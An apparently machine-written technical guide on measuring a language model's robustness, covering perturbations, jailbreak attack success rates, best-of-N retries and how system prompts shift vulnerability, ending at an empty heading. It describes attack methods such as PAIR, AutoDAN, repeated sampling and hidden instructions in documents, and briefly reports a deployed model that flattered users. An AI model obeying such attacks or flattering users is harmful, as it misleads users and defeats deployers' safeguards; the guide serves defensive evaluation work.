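# Measuring a language model's robustness before prompt optimisation or fine-tuning

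## What a robustness baseline is and why it comes first

A robustness baseline measures how a language-model system behaves under a fixed set of perturbed and hostile prompts before anyone changes the system. After rewriting the system's instructions or retraining the model, a team repeats the measurement and compares the two results. Teams that build on language models tend to check only whether the system got better at its task.

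A system includes the model's configuration as well as the model itself. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as the product of both, with the configuration including the system prompt, the temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words), the maximum output length and other settings. Changing any of these creates a different system for purposes of measurement.

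### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

The system prompt is text that a deployer places before the user's messages. It may give the model a role, a format, a tone and a list of things to decline. Prompt optimisation means rewriting a prompt to raise a chosen score, and people often do it by hand. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make its coding tool, Claude Code, less wordy by adding a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it.

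Software can also rewrite prompts. An automatic optimiser proposes a new prompt, scores it on a development set (sample tasks with some means of marking the answers), keeps it if it does well, and repeats. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser of the same name. It starts with a pool containing only the original prompt. In each round it picks a prompt from the pool and runs the system on a small batch of tasks. A language model then reads the transcripts, scores and any error messages, and revises the prompt to fix what went wrong. If the revision scores higher than the prompt it was based on for the same batch, it joins the pool and the optimiser scores it on a larger validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set. In one of the paper's examples, GEPA expanded a one-sentence request for a search query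 into a page of advice on how to find documents that an earlier search had missed. GEPA does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Staff first train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. A firm adapting a model to its own field may work on a far smaller scale. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on as few as 476 questions and answers. OpenAI published its explanation because a new version of GPT-4o had begun to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger in April 2025.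 Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy.

### Two properties that share a name

People use "robustness" to mean two things. One is task performance that holds under perturbations, which are changes to a prompt that should not change the right response, such as a typo, a doubled space, a stray newline or a paraphrase. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a perturbation as meaning-preserving only if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. In the paper's tests, such perturbations lowered average performance by up to about 21%. The drop depended heavily on the type of perturbation. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level perturbation (typos, split or merged words) lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance by about 6.5%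 on average, and the worst paraphrase lowered it by about 0.4%.

"Robustness" also means that a system's safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them. An attack is a prompt, or a change to one, meant to make the system do what it should refuse or ignore. The attacker may wrap a request for weapon-making instructions in a role-play, write it in code, or tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Testers call the plain request, before any of these changes, the seed prompt. They send the attacked versions to the system, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each response gave the attacker what they wanted. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked requests that the judge counts as successful, under a stated rule for counting attempts.

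In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 264 seed prompts, first plain and then under attack, and unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call the difference in safe responses between the two conditions the Resilience Gap. They use "baseline" for the results on plain seed prompts, but a baseline measured before prompt optimisation or fine-tuning includes both the plain and the attacked prompts.

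A system can be strong in one of these properties and weak in the other. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) scored more than 120 models on both, on a scale where 100 is best. To test the effect of wording, they had the models classify the sentiment of texts that were rewritten in Shakespearean or biblical style or were full of typos. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 88.6 on this test but only 47.8 on resisting jailbreaks, which are attacks on a model's safeguards. The far smaller Llama 3.2 1B did worse on the altered texts, with 49.2, but better on the jailbreaks, with 67.6.

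The small model's 49.2 is a score on altered text, with no clean score subtracted, so it may partly reflect poor classification regardless of wording. A model can also withstand an attack because it fails to understand the attack. Maple and colleagues list this among the possible reasons why some of their systems performed barely worse, or even better, under attack, and they remark that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". A baseline therefore needs ordinary tasks as well as hostile prompts, and one number will not summarise it.

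### Why the first measurement must precede the change

Suppose a team optimises its system prompt, runs an attack test on the result and finds an attack success rate (ASR) of 8%. If the old prompt's ASR was 20%, the optimisation unexpectedly made the model more robust. If it was 2%, attacks now succeed four times as often. If it was 7% or 9%, robustness probably hasn't changed. The team can't find out which of these happened by testing only the new prompt, however many tests it runs.

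The task score does not show whether optimisation has made a model less robust. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, point out that an optimiser can rewrite everything in the prompt but receives only the target metric, so a practitioner who checks only that metric would miss a loss anywhere else. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) explains that automatic search assumes improvements on the validation data are informative about unseen examples. This is reasonable enough for unseen examples of the same task, but a jailbreak is not one of those. An optimiser that works on clean questions about invoices never tests a candidate prompt against an attack, so it does not penalise a candidate for dropping its sentence about refusals or putting it after two pages of advice on invoices.

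In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured the attack success rate (ASR) before optimising and found it was 7% to 8%. During optimisation, the ASR peaked at 5% when the score rewarded helpfulness and at 27% when the score rewarded correctness, although the score rose in both cases. They optimised on harmful requests, so their optimiser had hostile examples to work with, which clean task data would not have provided.

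The team probably can't rely on the model's developer for its first measurement, because a figure for the default configuration may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves behind a deployer's own system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) held the attacks fixed and changed only the system prompt, giving the model a personality unrelated to safety. In the most extreme cases among seven older open models, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2% to 58% in one and fell from 54% to 2% in another. A quick check that the system still refuses plainly harmful requests would have missed these changes, because without an attack those requests succeeded 0% of the time under every system prompt tested.

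A team that keeps its old prompt can sometimes measure the baseline after changing the system, and a late baseline is better than none. But by then the provider may have replaced or retired the model the prompt ran on, and the model that serves as judge may have changed as well. People who already know that the task score rose by ten points are also badly placed to decide impartially which attacks should count and how much loss is tolerable. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, metrics and stopping rules before their main runs, and a team with a product to ship needs that discipline at least as much.

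### What a baseline is for

A baseline is mainly useful for separating the weaknesses that prompt optimisation or fine-tuning causes from those the model already had. Pandey and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 18.8% before fine-tuning their model. The rate was 20.0% after fine-tuning on an electrical engineering dataset. When they fine-tuned on deliberately harmful examples instead, it was 61.7%, although general task scores changed little. Without the baseline, one might blame the engineering data for the whole 20.0%, when most of that weakness was present before fine-tuning.

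A team can attribute a difference in results to a change in the system only if everything else stays the same and the team knows how much the result varies when nothing changes. This variation is the noise floor, the difference between two measurements of the unchanged system. Han and Kim ran their initial prompt twice and found new violations on at most 0.7% of items for any requirement, so a ten-point shift would be hard to attribute to chance. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the result for the same starting prompt was 7% in some runs and 8% in others, so a one-point difference there is not evidence of an effect.

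A baseline also helps a team choose how many prompts to use in the later test, because the random error in a success rate depends on the rate itself. If the true rate is *p* and there are *n* independent prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 300 prompts, this is about 1.6 percentage points when *p* is 8% and about 2.9 when *p* is 50%. A team that expects a low ASR and finds a high one will need more prompts than it planned to detect the same shift.

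A baseline can show that a system was already weak. If half of all attacks succeed with the original prompt and half still succeed after a change, the change has done no harm, but the team has a serious problem that the optimiser did not cause. A weak baseline can also hide damage. On one task, 90.4% of the outputs from Han and Kim's initial prompt broke that prompt's strict format rule, which left little room for violations to increase.

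A baseline describes how one configuration responded to one set of prompts, as scored by one judge, so even a good baseline does not show that a model is safe. Maple and colleagues use only attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and they exclude attacks that unfold over several turns or work through tools, but real attackers do not have these limits. The gaps matter less when comparing results before and after a change, because both measurements share them, but they matter a great deal if the change introduces a weakness that none of the prompts tests.

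### The steps in order

Most of the work comes before the change.

1. Define the system under test, the attacker it should withstand, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. Build the prompt set: ordinary tasks with perturbed versions, harmful seed prompts with attacked versions, and harmless requests that look suspicious, which catch over-refusal (refusing a harmless request).
3. Score the current system's responses on a first run, and find out how often the judge gets it wrong.
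4. Size the test, using those first scores to work out how many prompts and repeats it takes to detect a loss worth caring about.
5. Freeze the prompts, the judge, the settings and the rule for the decision, including the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of robustness that the team will accept. Then run the full baseline, twice, to get the noise floor.
6. Change the system prompt or the weights, and nothing else, keeping the baseline prompts out of the optimiser's development set and out of the training data.
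7. Measure again under the frozen conditions, and compare the old and new systems prompt by prompt.
8. Decide whether to accept the change, by the rule from step 5.

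## Defining the system, the attacker and the success rate

If attacks succeed on 24 of 300 prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) on those prompts is 8%. A team deciding whether to ship a new system prompt cares about requests it has not tried, so it has to treat the 8% as an estimate of some probability. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that testers often go straight from a vague idea such as "safety" to a set of numbers without deciding which probability the numbers estimate, and they propose a way to decide.

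### The probability behind the rate

Their definition needs a success criterion, a distribution of requests and a statement of the attacker's conditions, which together they call a probabilistic threat model. The criterion, *s*, equals 1 if a response is undesirable and 0 if it is not. If *P* is a random request from the distribution, and *R* is the system's response when an attacker presents *P* under those conditions, the target quantity is

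θ = Pr[*s*(*R*, *P*) = 1].

A test estimates θ from a finite list of seed prompts, with a fallible judge standing in for *s*.

A criterion can be precise but worthless, like Chouldechova and colleagues' hypothetical rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The flaws in real criteria are less obvious. If an attacker tries to get an assistant that answers questions about invoices to reveal another customer's invoice, the attack might count as successful when the assistant agrees to help, when it queries the database, or only when it prints the invoice. WASP, a test of web-browsing agents cited by Maple and colleagues, scores separately whether an attack diverts the agent and whether the attacker's goal is achieved. A new system prompt could easily change one of these rates without changing the other.

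The distribution of requests determines how far the result generalises. If the seed prompts are a random sample of the hostile requests that users send, the ASR estimates how often such requests succeed in use. With an invented list, it estimates how often requests like those on the list succeed, which may be quite different. This problem affects comparisons between topics most. If a system has an ASR of 10% on fraud and 30% on adult content, it may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content prompts may be milder. A comparison before and after a change mostly avoids the problem if it uses the same prompts both times.

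The attacker's conditions cover access, knowledge and effort. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who sends one prompt and reads one response, in an exchange with no memory. This attacker cannot see the weights, the training data, the system prompt or the safety filters, and cannot tamper with training or break into the surrounding infrastructure. These assumptions describe a stranger using a public chat window reasonably well. A team that has to defend against someone who emails a fake invoice with hidden instructions, knowing that the assistant will read it, needs a different test.

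An attacker's effort is hard to define. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that two attacks with the same number of responses may need very different amounts of computation, because one also runs a second model to rewrite its prompts or calculates gradients (how the model's output would shift with small changes to the input). For most deployers, the number of attempts is the part of the effort that matters, and changing it can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR).

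### Two requirements for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the two target probabilities. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR is a sound measurement of its target.

They illustrate coherence with a clinical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, however many patients are enrolled. A team makes the same mistake if it measures the old system prompt with one response per request, then gives the new one to testers who retry until an attack succeeds. The second ASR will probably be higher even if the new prompt is better.

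The requests can undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues took the ten requests on political activities from an earlier study's set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and checked them against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. Several of the ten are only questions about whether the model *can* do something. The judge can also undermine validity if it makes errors more often on the new system's responses than on the old system's, because this can create a difference where there is none.

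Repeating the same procedure does not guarantee validity either. If a test's text gets into the next model version's training data, that version scores better because it has seen the test. A team causes this problem when it fine-tunes on transcripts from its own attack test. Conversely, two different procedures can validly measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different tests but should share a definition. A team whose new system prompt makes the assistant reply in French may need a different judge for the second measurement, and should check that the new judge applies the same criterion as the old one.

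### One attempt or many

The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds, not the share of attempts that succeed. It therefore depends on how many attempts each request gets. The one-shot ASR allows one response per request. The any-of-*K* ASR counts a request as successful if any of *K* responses succeeds.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this matters by analysing a 2023 comparison, by Huang and colleagues, of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request alone and varies the decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words. It sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. The other attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, used 500 steps to search for a string of characters to add to the request,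 then took one response to the final version. Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 0.89 and Greedy Coordinate Gradient 0.31, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the former, their own method, was more effective.

A little algebra shows why that does not follow. Suppose each response to a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

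1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each attempt has a success probability *p* of 1%, the chance that at least one of *K* = 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98%. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but its success rate of 0.89 against the rival's 0.31 is no evidence of that. A fairer comparison would also give the rival 392 attempts, using the strings it tried during its search.

The formula applies to a single request, but a test has many, and their average success rate is not enough to calculate the ASR over repeated tries. For example, two systems could both have a one-shot ASR of 2%. If every request to the first system succeeds 2% of the time, 50 tries at each give an ASR of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If 2% of requests to the second always succeed and the rest never do, 50 tries still give 2%. For a given average, the any-of-*K* ASR is highest when all requests are equally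 likely to succeed and lowest when each one either always succeeds or never does.

Real systems fall somewhere between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of success probabilities across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Averaging (1 − *p*)^*K* over that distribution gives

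any-of-*K* ASR = 1 − Γ(*a* + *b*)Γ(*b* + *K*) / [Γ(*b*)Γ(*a* + *b* + *K*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 19.6 the one-shot ASR is again 2%, and the any-of-50 ASR is about 40%. When *K* is large, the share of requests that still hold out shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−*a*).

This lets a team predict the effect of more attempts than it can run. If *A* is the any-of-*n* ASR after *n* tries per request, the estimate for a larger *K* is 1 − (1 − *A*)(*n*/*K*)^*a*. Suppose the attack has succeeded on 30% of requests after 100 tries and *a* is 0.4. The predicted rate for 1,000 tries is then about 72%. In tests by Feng and colleagues, such predictions differed from the true 1,000-try rate by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The fitted *a* applies only to one combination of requests,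 attack, system and judge, so the team has to estimate it again after the system changes.

Allowing more attempts can also reverse a ranking. Feng and colleagues found that an attack making simple random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM, another attack, on the first try against GPT-4.1 mini, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on the older Vicuna 7B, repeatedly rewriting the request beat DeepInception, which wraps the request in a nested science-fiction story, by 32 percentage points. When both attacks could use at most five responses per request, rewriting lost by 50 points. They had also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole swing. A new system prompt could likewise be safer than the old one on the first try and less safe by the fiftieth.

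Repeating a plain request may even make a jailbreak unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 plain requests mentioned above to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, and got an any-of-50 ASR of 0.83. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 0.88 on that model and most stayed below 0.6, though with a different judge. The 0.83 needs some discounting because the temperature was 2.0, which makes the choice of words far more random than would be acceptable in most products, and because many of the requests were not clearly harmful.

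Nguyen and colleagues tested the same model under more ordinary conditions, using 50 harmful requests and a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, none of the plain requests succeeded. With 100 responses per request, half succeeded according to a language-model judge, and all succeeded according to a rule that only looked for refusal phrases. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. Picking the best of 100 also gives the judge 100 chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. The true figure may therefore be below half, but it is very unlikely to be the zero measured with one response per request.

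A baseline should therefore report the one-shot ASR and at least one any-of-*K* ASR, with *K* chosen to match how many attempts the attacker can make. A company that suspends accounts after a few flagged messages might use a *K* of five, while one that sells anonymous access should use a *K* in the hundreds.

The team should also store every response separately, with its request, attack, attempt number and the judge's verdict. It can then calculate the rate for any smaller *K*. If *c* of the *n* stored responses to a request succeeded, the estimated chance that *K* responses include a success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*)/C(*n*, *K*), where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*. With one success among ten responses, the any-of-5 figure is 50%. This only works if the test collects all *n* responses, and many attack programs stop at the first success. Without detailed logs,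 a team usually can't correct a badly defined ASR afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not good enough.

### The system prompt is part of what is measured

In one experiment, Park and colleagues changed only the system prompt and tested seven open models against three attacks. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly, LAA uses the target model's next-word probabilities, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The researchers prepared each attack against the default configuration, then sent the same attack text to the model under five system prompts, each describing one of the "Big Five" personality traits. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word, so random word choice should not explain the differences in results.

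A prompt's effect on attack success can be hard to predict from its wording. The largest rise in attack success rate, from 2% to 58%, came when LAA was used on Llama 2 7B with a prompt telling the model to be conscientious, organised and cautious. The same prompt hardly changed the success rates of the other two attacks on that model. The largest fall, from 54% to 2%, came when AutoDAN was used on Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt describing an agreeable person.

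In 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one of the five personality prompts gave a higher ASR than the default prompt. Each rate is based on 50 requests, and in nine of the 18 pairs the increase was only one or two requests. The highest of five rates will often exceed the default rate by that much even if the prompts make no systematic difference. The other nine increases range from 6 to 56 percentage points and are harder to attribute to chance.

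The biggest rise also appeared on a larger set of 520 requests, where the ASR went from 1.5% to 53.9%. On two other sets of requests, which Park and colleagues scored with a simpler judge, the ASR was 0% under every prompt. At a temperature of 1, the default ASR in this case was 20% instead of 2%, and the gaps between system prompts narrowed. So the effect of a system prompt depends on the model, the attack, the requests and the temperature.

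Job descriptions, which are more usual in a product than personality descriptions, have much the same effect on ASR. When Park and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 15 role prompts that users had shared online, all 15 raised its ASR under LAA from the default 2% to between 10% ("Executive Assistant") and 86% ("Creative Writing Coach"). With the same prompts on the 13B version, ASR ranged from 4% to 64%, compared with a default of 14%.

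Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, found a similar spread in a much larger test. They ran Google's Gemma 3 4B under 100 system prompts written by another model, with 2,622 test prompts for each system prompt, and the ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. All these models are small, and most are old. The ASR of current frontier models may vary less between system prompts, but a team would need to measure that before relying on it.

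The software around a model can also change its test results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes tests of six leading models, directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that break up a task, call the model several times and combine the results. Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the overall variation in safety scores, but some had large effects in opposite directions on different models. On the same sycophancy test, a scaffold that splits the input and merges the answers lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points. The tests used safety questions, not jailbreaks, but there is no obvious reason why jailbreak results should be less sensitive to scaffolding.

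If a product has one system prompt, the baseline should use that exact prompt inside the software that surrounds it in production. A run with no system prompt is useful only for comparison with published figures. A team that plans to ship a new prompt with fine-tuned weights also needs to measure the new weights with the old prompt, to separate the effects of the two changes.

If customers write their own system prompts, the baseline should cover a sample of them and give the rate for each, because an average would hide a customer whose assistant fails against four in five attacks. For hundreds of system prompts, Helm and colleagues offer a screen that requires less testing than a full evaluation of each. It combines a configuration's results on a few test prompts with the results of already tested configurations that respond similarly. In identifying the most vulnerable quarter of 100 configurations,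 the screen scored 0.73 with ten test prompts and 0.86 with 50, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.25.

Any rewording of a prompt may shift the ASR. Park and colleagues had a model paraphrase each personality prompt ten times, keeping the meaning. On Llama 2 13B under LAA, the original "agreeable" prompt had an ASR of 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18.4%. A team that wants to know whether its prompt optimiser tends to weaken safeguards should therefore also measure a few paraphrases of the old prompt. If their ASRs vary by as much as the difference between the old and new prompts, that difference may be due to rewording alone. Whatever the cause, the team still has to decide whether to ship the new prompt.

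### The configuration to freeze and record

There is no settled standard for what to record about a test. The US standards agency NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. The list below covers what a team would need to repeat the test.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact dated version, or a checksum of the weights. For a model run in-house, also the hardware, the software version and the numerical precision. |
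| Prompt | The full text that reaches the model: system prompt, template, worked examples, tool descriptions and any inserted documents. |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, limits on the choice of words (top-*k* and top-*p*), repetition penalty and random seed. |
| Output limit | The maximum length, and how many responses reached it. |
| Tools and scaffold | Which tools the model can call, with what permissions, and the version of the code that calls it. |
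| Filters | Any classifier that screens prompts or responses, its threshold, and how the test scores a blocked request. |
| Attempts | Responses per request, the stopping rule, and whether each attempt starts a fresh conversation. |
| Judge | The model or rule, its instructions and its threshold. |
| Dates | When each run started and finished. |

A fixed seed or a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical responses. Chouldechova and colleagues set a model to always choose the most likely word and still got different responses to the same request, possibly because they had split the model across several graphics processors and used low-precision numbers. The output limit alone can also change the attack success rate (ASR).

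The system being tested may include the provider's filters. If a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the user is protected, but the result gives no information about the model itself. Helm and colleagues count such blocks, and empty responses, as refusals, which is sensible when the same filter will be used in production. A team that tests through one provider and deploys through another should record blocks separately. Otherwise, it will attribute refusals to the model that came from a filter it won't have in production.

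The dates matter because hosted models change. Some of the versions that Helm and colleagues tested are no longer available, so a record of the settings isn't enough to rerun those tests. A team that has saved the responses can still score them with a new judge. Maple and colleagues keep the outputs, scores, timestamps, system identifiers and attack prompts in secure storage, open to authorised auditors. A smaller team should also restrict access to its saved responses.

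## Choosing the test prompts, perturbations and attacks

After fixing the configuration, a team has to choose the test prompts. Perturbed versions of ordinary tasks are the easiest to produce, since a short program can make thousands of them, but if they are made carelessly, the team ends up measuring something other than robustness.

### Perturbations that should change nothing

Romanou and colleagues sort perturbations into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, split or merged words, missing function words and extra spaces. Padding adds quotation marks, spaces or newlines to both ends of the prompt. Augmentation adds material the task does not need, such as a persona or an emotional appeal. Paraphrasing rewords the question. A team should also vary the order of the parts in its template, for example by putting a customer's invoice before the question instead of after it. Romanou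 and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that models are sensitive to the order of answer options in multiple-choice tests and of worked examples in prompts.

Tests like these predate ChatGPT; TextFlint, a toolkit from 2021, covered both word-level changes and paraphrases. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) proposed an index of prompt sensitivity and complained that standard benchmarks and many of the documents developers publish with new models ignored the subject. According to Romanou and colleagues, most of this older work tested small open models, and the few studies of leading models used only a narrow set of perturbations or a single benchmark.

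A small change can still alter the right answer. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level perturbations, and it flagged five as having lost something essential. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a comparison of quantities ambiguous. The researchers had already set their program not to add typos to equations. A team testing an invoice assistant should likewise leave amounts, dates and account numbers unchanged.

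Coding prompts need even more care. On HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions, word-level perturbations cut the score of the open model Qwen 32B from 37.20% to 0.92%. The models had copied the broken words into their programs, and a program with a variable named "numbe r" does not run. This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence that the models misunderstood the task.

The amount of perturbation also matters. Romanou and colleagues' default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more than most people make. In their tests on two larger open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose. Combining two perturbations can lower accuracy much more than either does alone. On one benchmark, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45 percentage points. A team with access to real messages should copy the kinds and amounts of error it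 finds there.

An evaluation should also save the altered text, since a description such as "10% typos" is not enough to recreate it. *perturber* (2026), which catalogues 68 perturbations in 11 families, warns that small differences between researchers' implementations make their robustness figures hard to compare.

### Measuring the loss

Let *A*₀ be the accuracy on clean prompts and *A*₁ to *A*ₘ the accuracies under *m* different perturbations. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.64% on clean text across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under six word-level perturbations, its average ranged from 72.15% (runs of extra spaces) to 78.45% (spaces around punctuation). These results give the following figures.

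| Measure | Calculation | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of *A*₁ to *A*ₘ | 75.4% |
| Worst case | Lowest of *A*₁ to *A*ₘ | 72.15% |
| Best-to-worst spread | Highest minus lowest, including *A*₀ | 6.49 points |
| Relative performance drop | (clean − perturbed) / clean, here for the worst case | 8.3% |

The mean score across perturbations is a fair guide to everyday performance if the perturbations resemble what users type. The worst score matters more when one bad format could affect every request, as when a customer's software wraps all its messages in quotation marks. The worst score also tends to fall as a team adds perturbations, partly by chance, so the team has to use the same set before and after prompt optimisation or fine-tuning.

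Worst-case accuracy, taken as the lowest accuracy under any one perturbation, can hide how unreliable individual answers are. Suppose a system answers 100 clean questions correctly, and ten perturbations each break a different five. The worst-case accuracy is 95%, but the system answers only half the questions correctly every time. A team that stores results for each question can report both figures.

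Percentage points and relative drops can also rank systems differently. Romanou and colleagues report a drop of "up to about 21%", measured in percentage points. It came from adding quotation marks at both ends of the prompt, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.48% to 21.87%, a relative drop of about 50%. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the same perturbation lowered that model's accuracy from 33.13% to 10.67% and Qwen3 8B's from 76.72% to 49.38%. Qwen lost more percentage points (27.34 against 22.46), but Llama lost a larger share of its right answers (68% against 36%).

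Llama's 10.67% is lower than the score expected from guessing on questions with four or five options. The scoring program accepted only answers inside a special tag, so it probably couldn't read an answer in many of Llama's responses. A team should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, because they need different fixes.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If a model correctly answers a share *q* of a question's versions, the variance for that question is *q*(1 − *q*), which is zero if the wording makes no difference. They average this over all questions and divide by the total variance of right and wrong answers. The result was roughly half for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These are upper limits, because they took only one response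 per version and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. A team that measures its noise floor can separate the two.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), by contrast, reports that changes such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect, and that no type of perturbation was consistently the hardest in ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. Romanou and colleagues' figures partly support the second finding. Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.61 points and GPT-5's by only 0.77, while paraphrases lowered GPT-5's by up to 5.66 points and did not lower Llama's. A team therefore cannot tell from published results which perturbation will hurt its own system. It should include several from each group and keep those that do no harm at first, since a new prompt may be sensitive to a perturbation that the old one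 handled well.

### Which part of the prompt to perturb

In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) divided prompts into five parts: a role, a directive (the instruction itself), additional information, the output format and worked examples. They altered one part at a time by inserting symbols, substituting synonyms, deleting words, rewriting a sentence or removing the whole part. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on 1,000 samples from each of four datasets, covering biomedical questions, translation, password strength and code. They counted an alteration as a successful attack if the answer was wrong, the translation poor or the code incorrect.

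The highest average "success" rate, 87.9%, came from removing the directive and keeping only the 20% of altered prompts that had become least like ordinary text. This rate is a poor measure of robustness because a model can't be expected to follow an instruction it never received. Without that filter, the four milder changes gave rates of about 60% when applied to the directive and 52% to 53% when applied to the role.

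Most of those errors were unrelated to the part of the prompt that the researchers altered. In a control condition that left every meaningful part alone, the rate was still about 55% for the milder changes, which is higher than the rate for changes to the role. The count evidently includes many tasks that the models would have failed anyway. Mild changes to the directive raised the rate about five to seven points above the control. This supports Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the directive is the most sensitive part, but the effect is much smaller than the headline rates suggest. Their averages hardly support their conclusion that changes to meaning do more damage than changes to form. With the filter on, inserted symbols did more damage than synonyms in four of the five parts.

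In most products the directive is in the system prompt, where users can't introduce typos, so test typos, stray spaces and padding belong in the user's message. The model's sensitivity to the directive's wording still matters because a prompt optimiser rewrites the directive, which is another reason to include paraphrases of the old system prompt in the baseline.

### When the clean score changes too

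Zheng and colleagues' control condition shows why a failure rate means little without a clean score. Before-and-after comparisons are harder still because the clean score also changes, since most optimisation aims to raise it.

For an attack that tries to make a system give wrong answers, one can calculate the attack success rate (ASR) over only those tasks that the system gets right without the attack. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, then

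accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

Suppose a new prompt raises clean accuracy from 60% to 80%, but the ASR also rises from 30% to 40%. Accuracy under attack then rises from 42% (0.6 × 0.7) to 48% (0.8 × 0.6). A team that looks only at accuracy under attack will conclude that the system became more robust, even though attacks now succeed more often and spoil 32 of every 100 tasks, up from 18.

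The same thing happens with typos and paraphrases. Rearranging the formula gives ASR = (clean − attacked) / clean, which equals the relative performance drop.

The rise in ASR from 30% to 40% has two possible explanations. The new prompt may solve the same 60 tasks as before when clean, and the same 42 under attack, plus 20 harder tasks, of which it solves only six under attack. The totals are then 80 and 48, so the ASR is 40% although nothing that worked before has become more fragile. Alternatively, the new prompt may no longer solve some of the original 42 under attack, but make up for them with other tasks. The team can check which happened by calculating each prompt's ASR on only the tasks that both prompts solve when clean.

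When clean accuracy falls, the attack success rate (ASR) can also fall even though the system gets fewer answers right under attack. If fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy from 60% to 40% and the ASR from 30% to 20%, accuracy under attack drops from 42% to 32%. A report should therefore give all three figures.

### Selecting harmful requests and attacks

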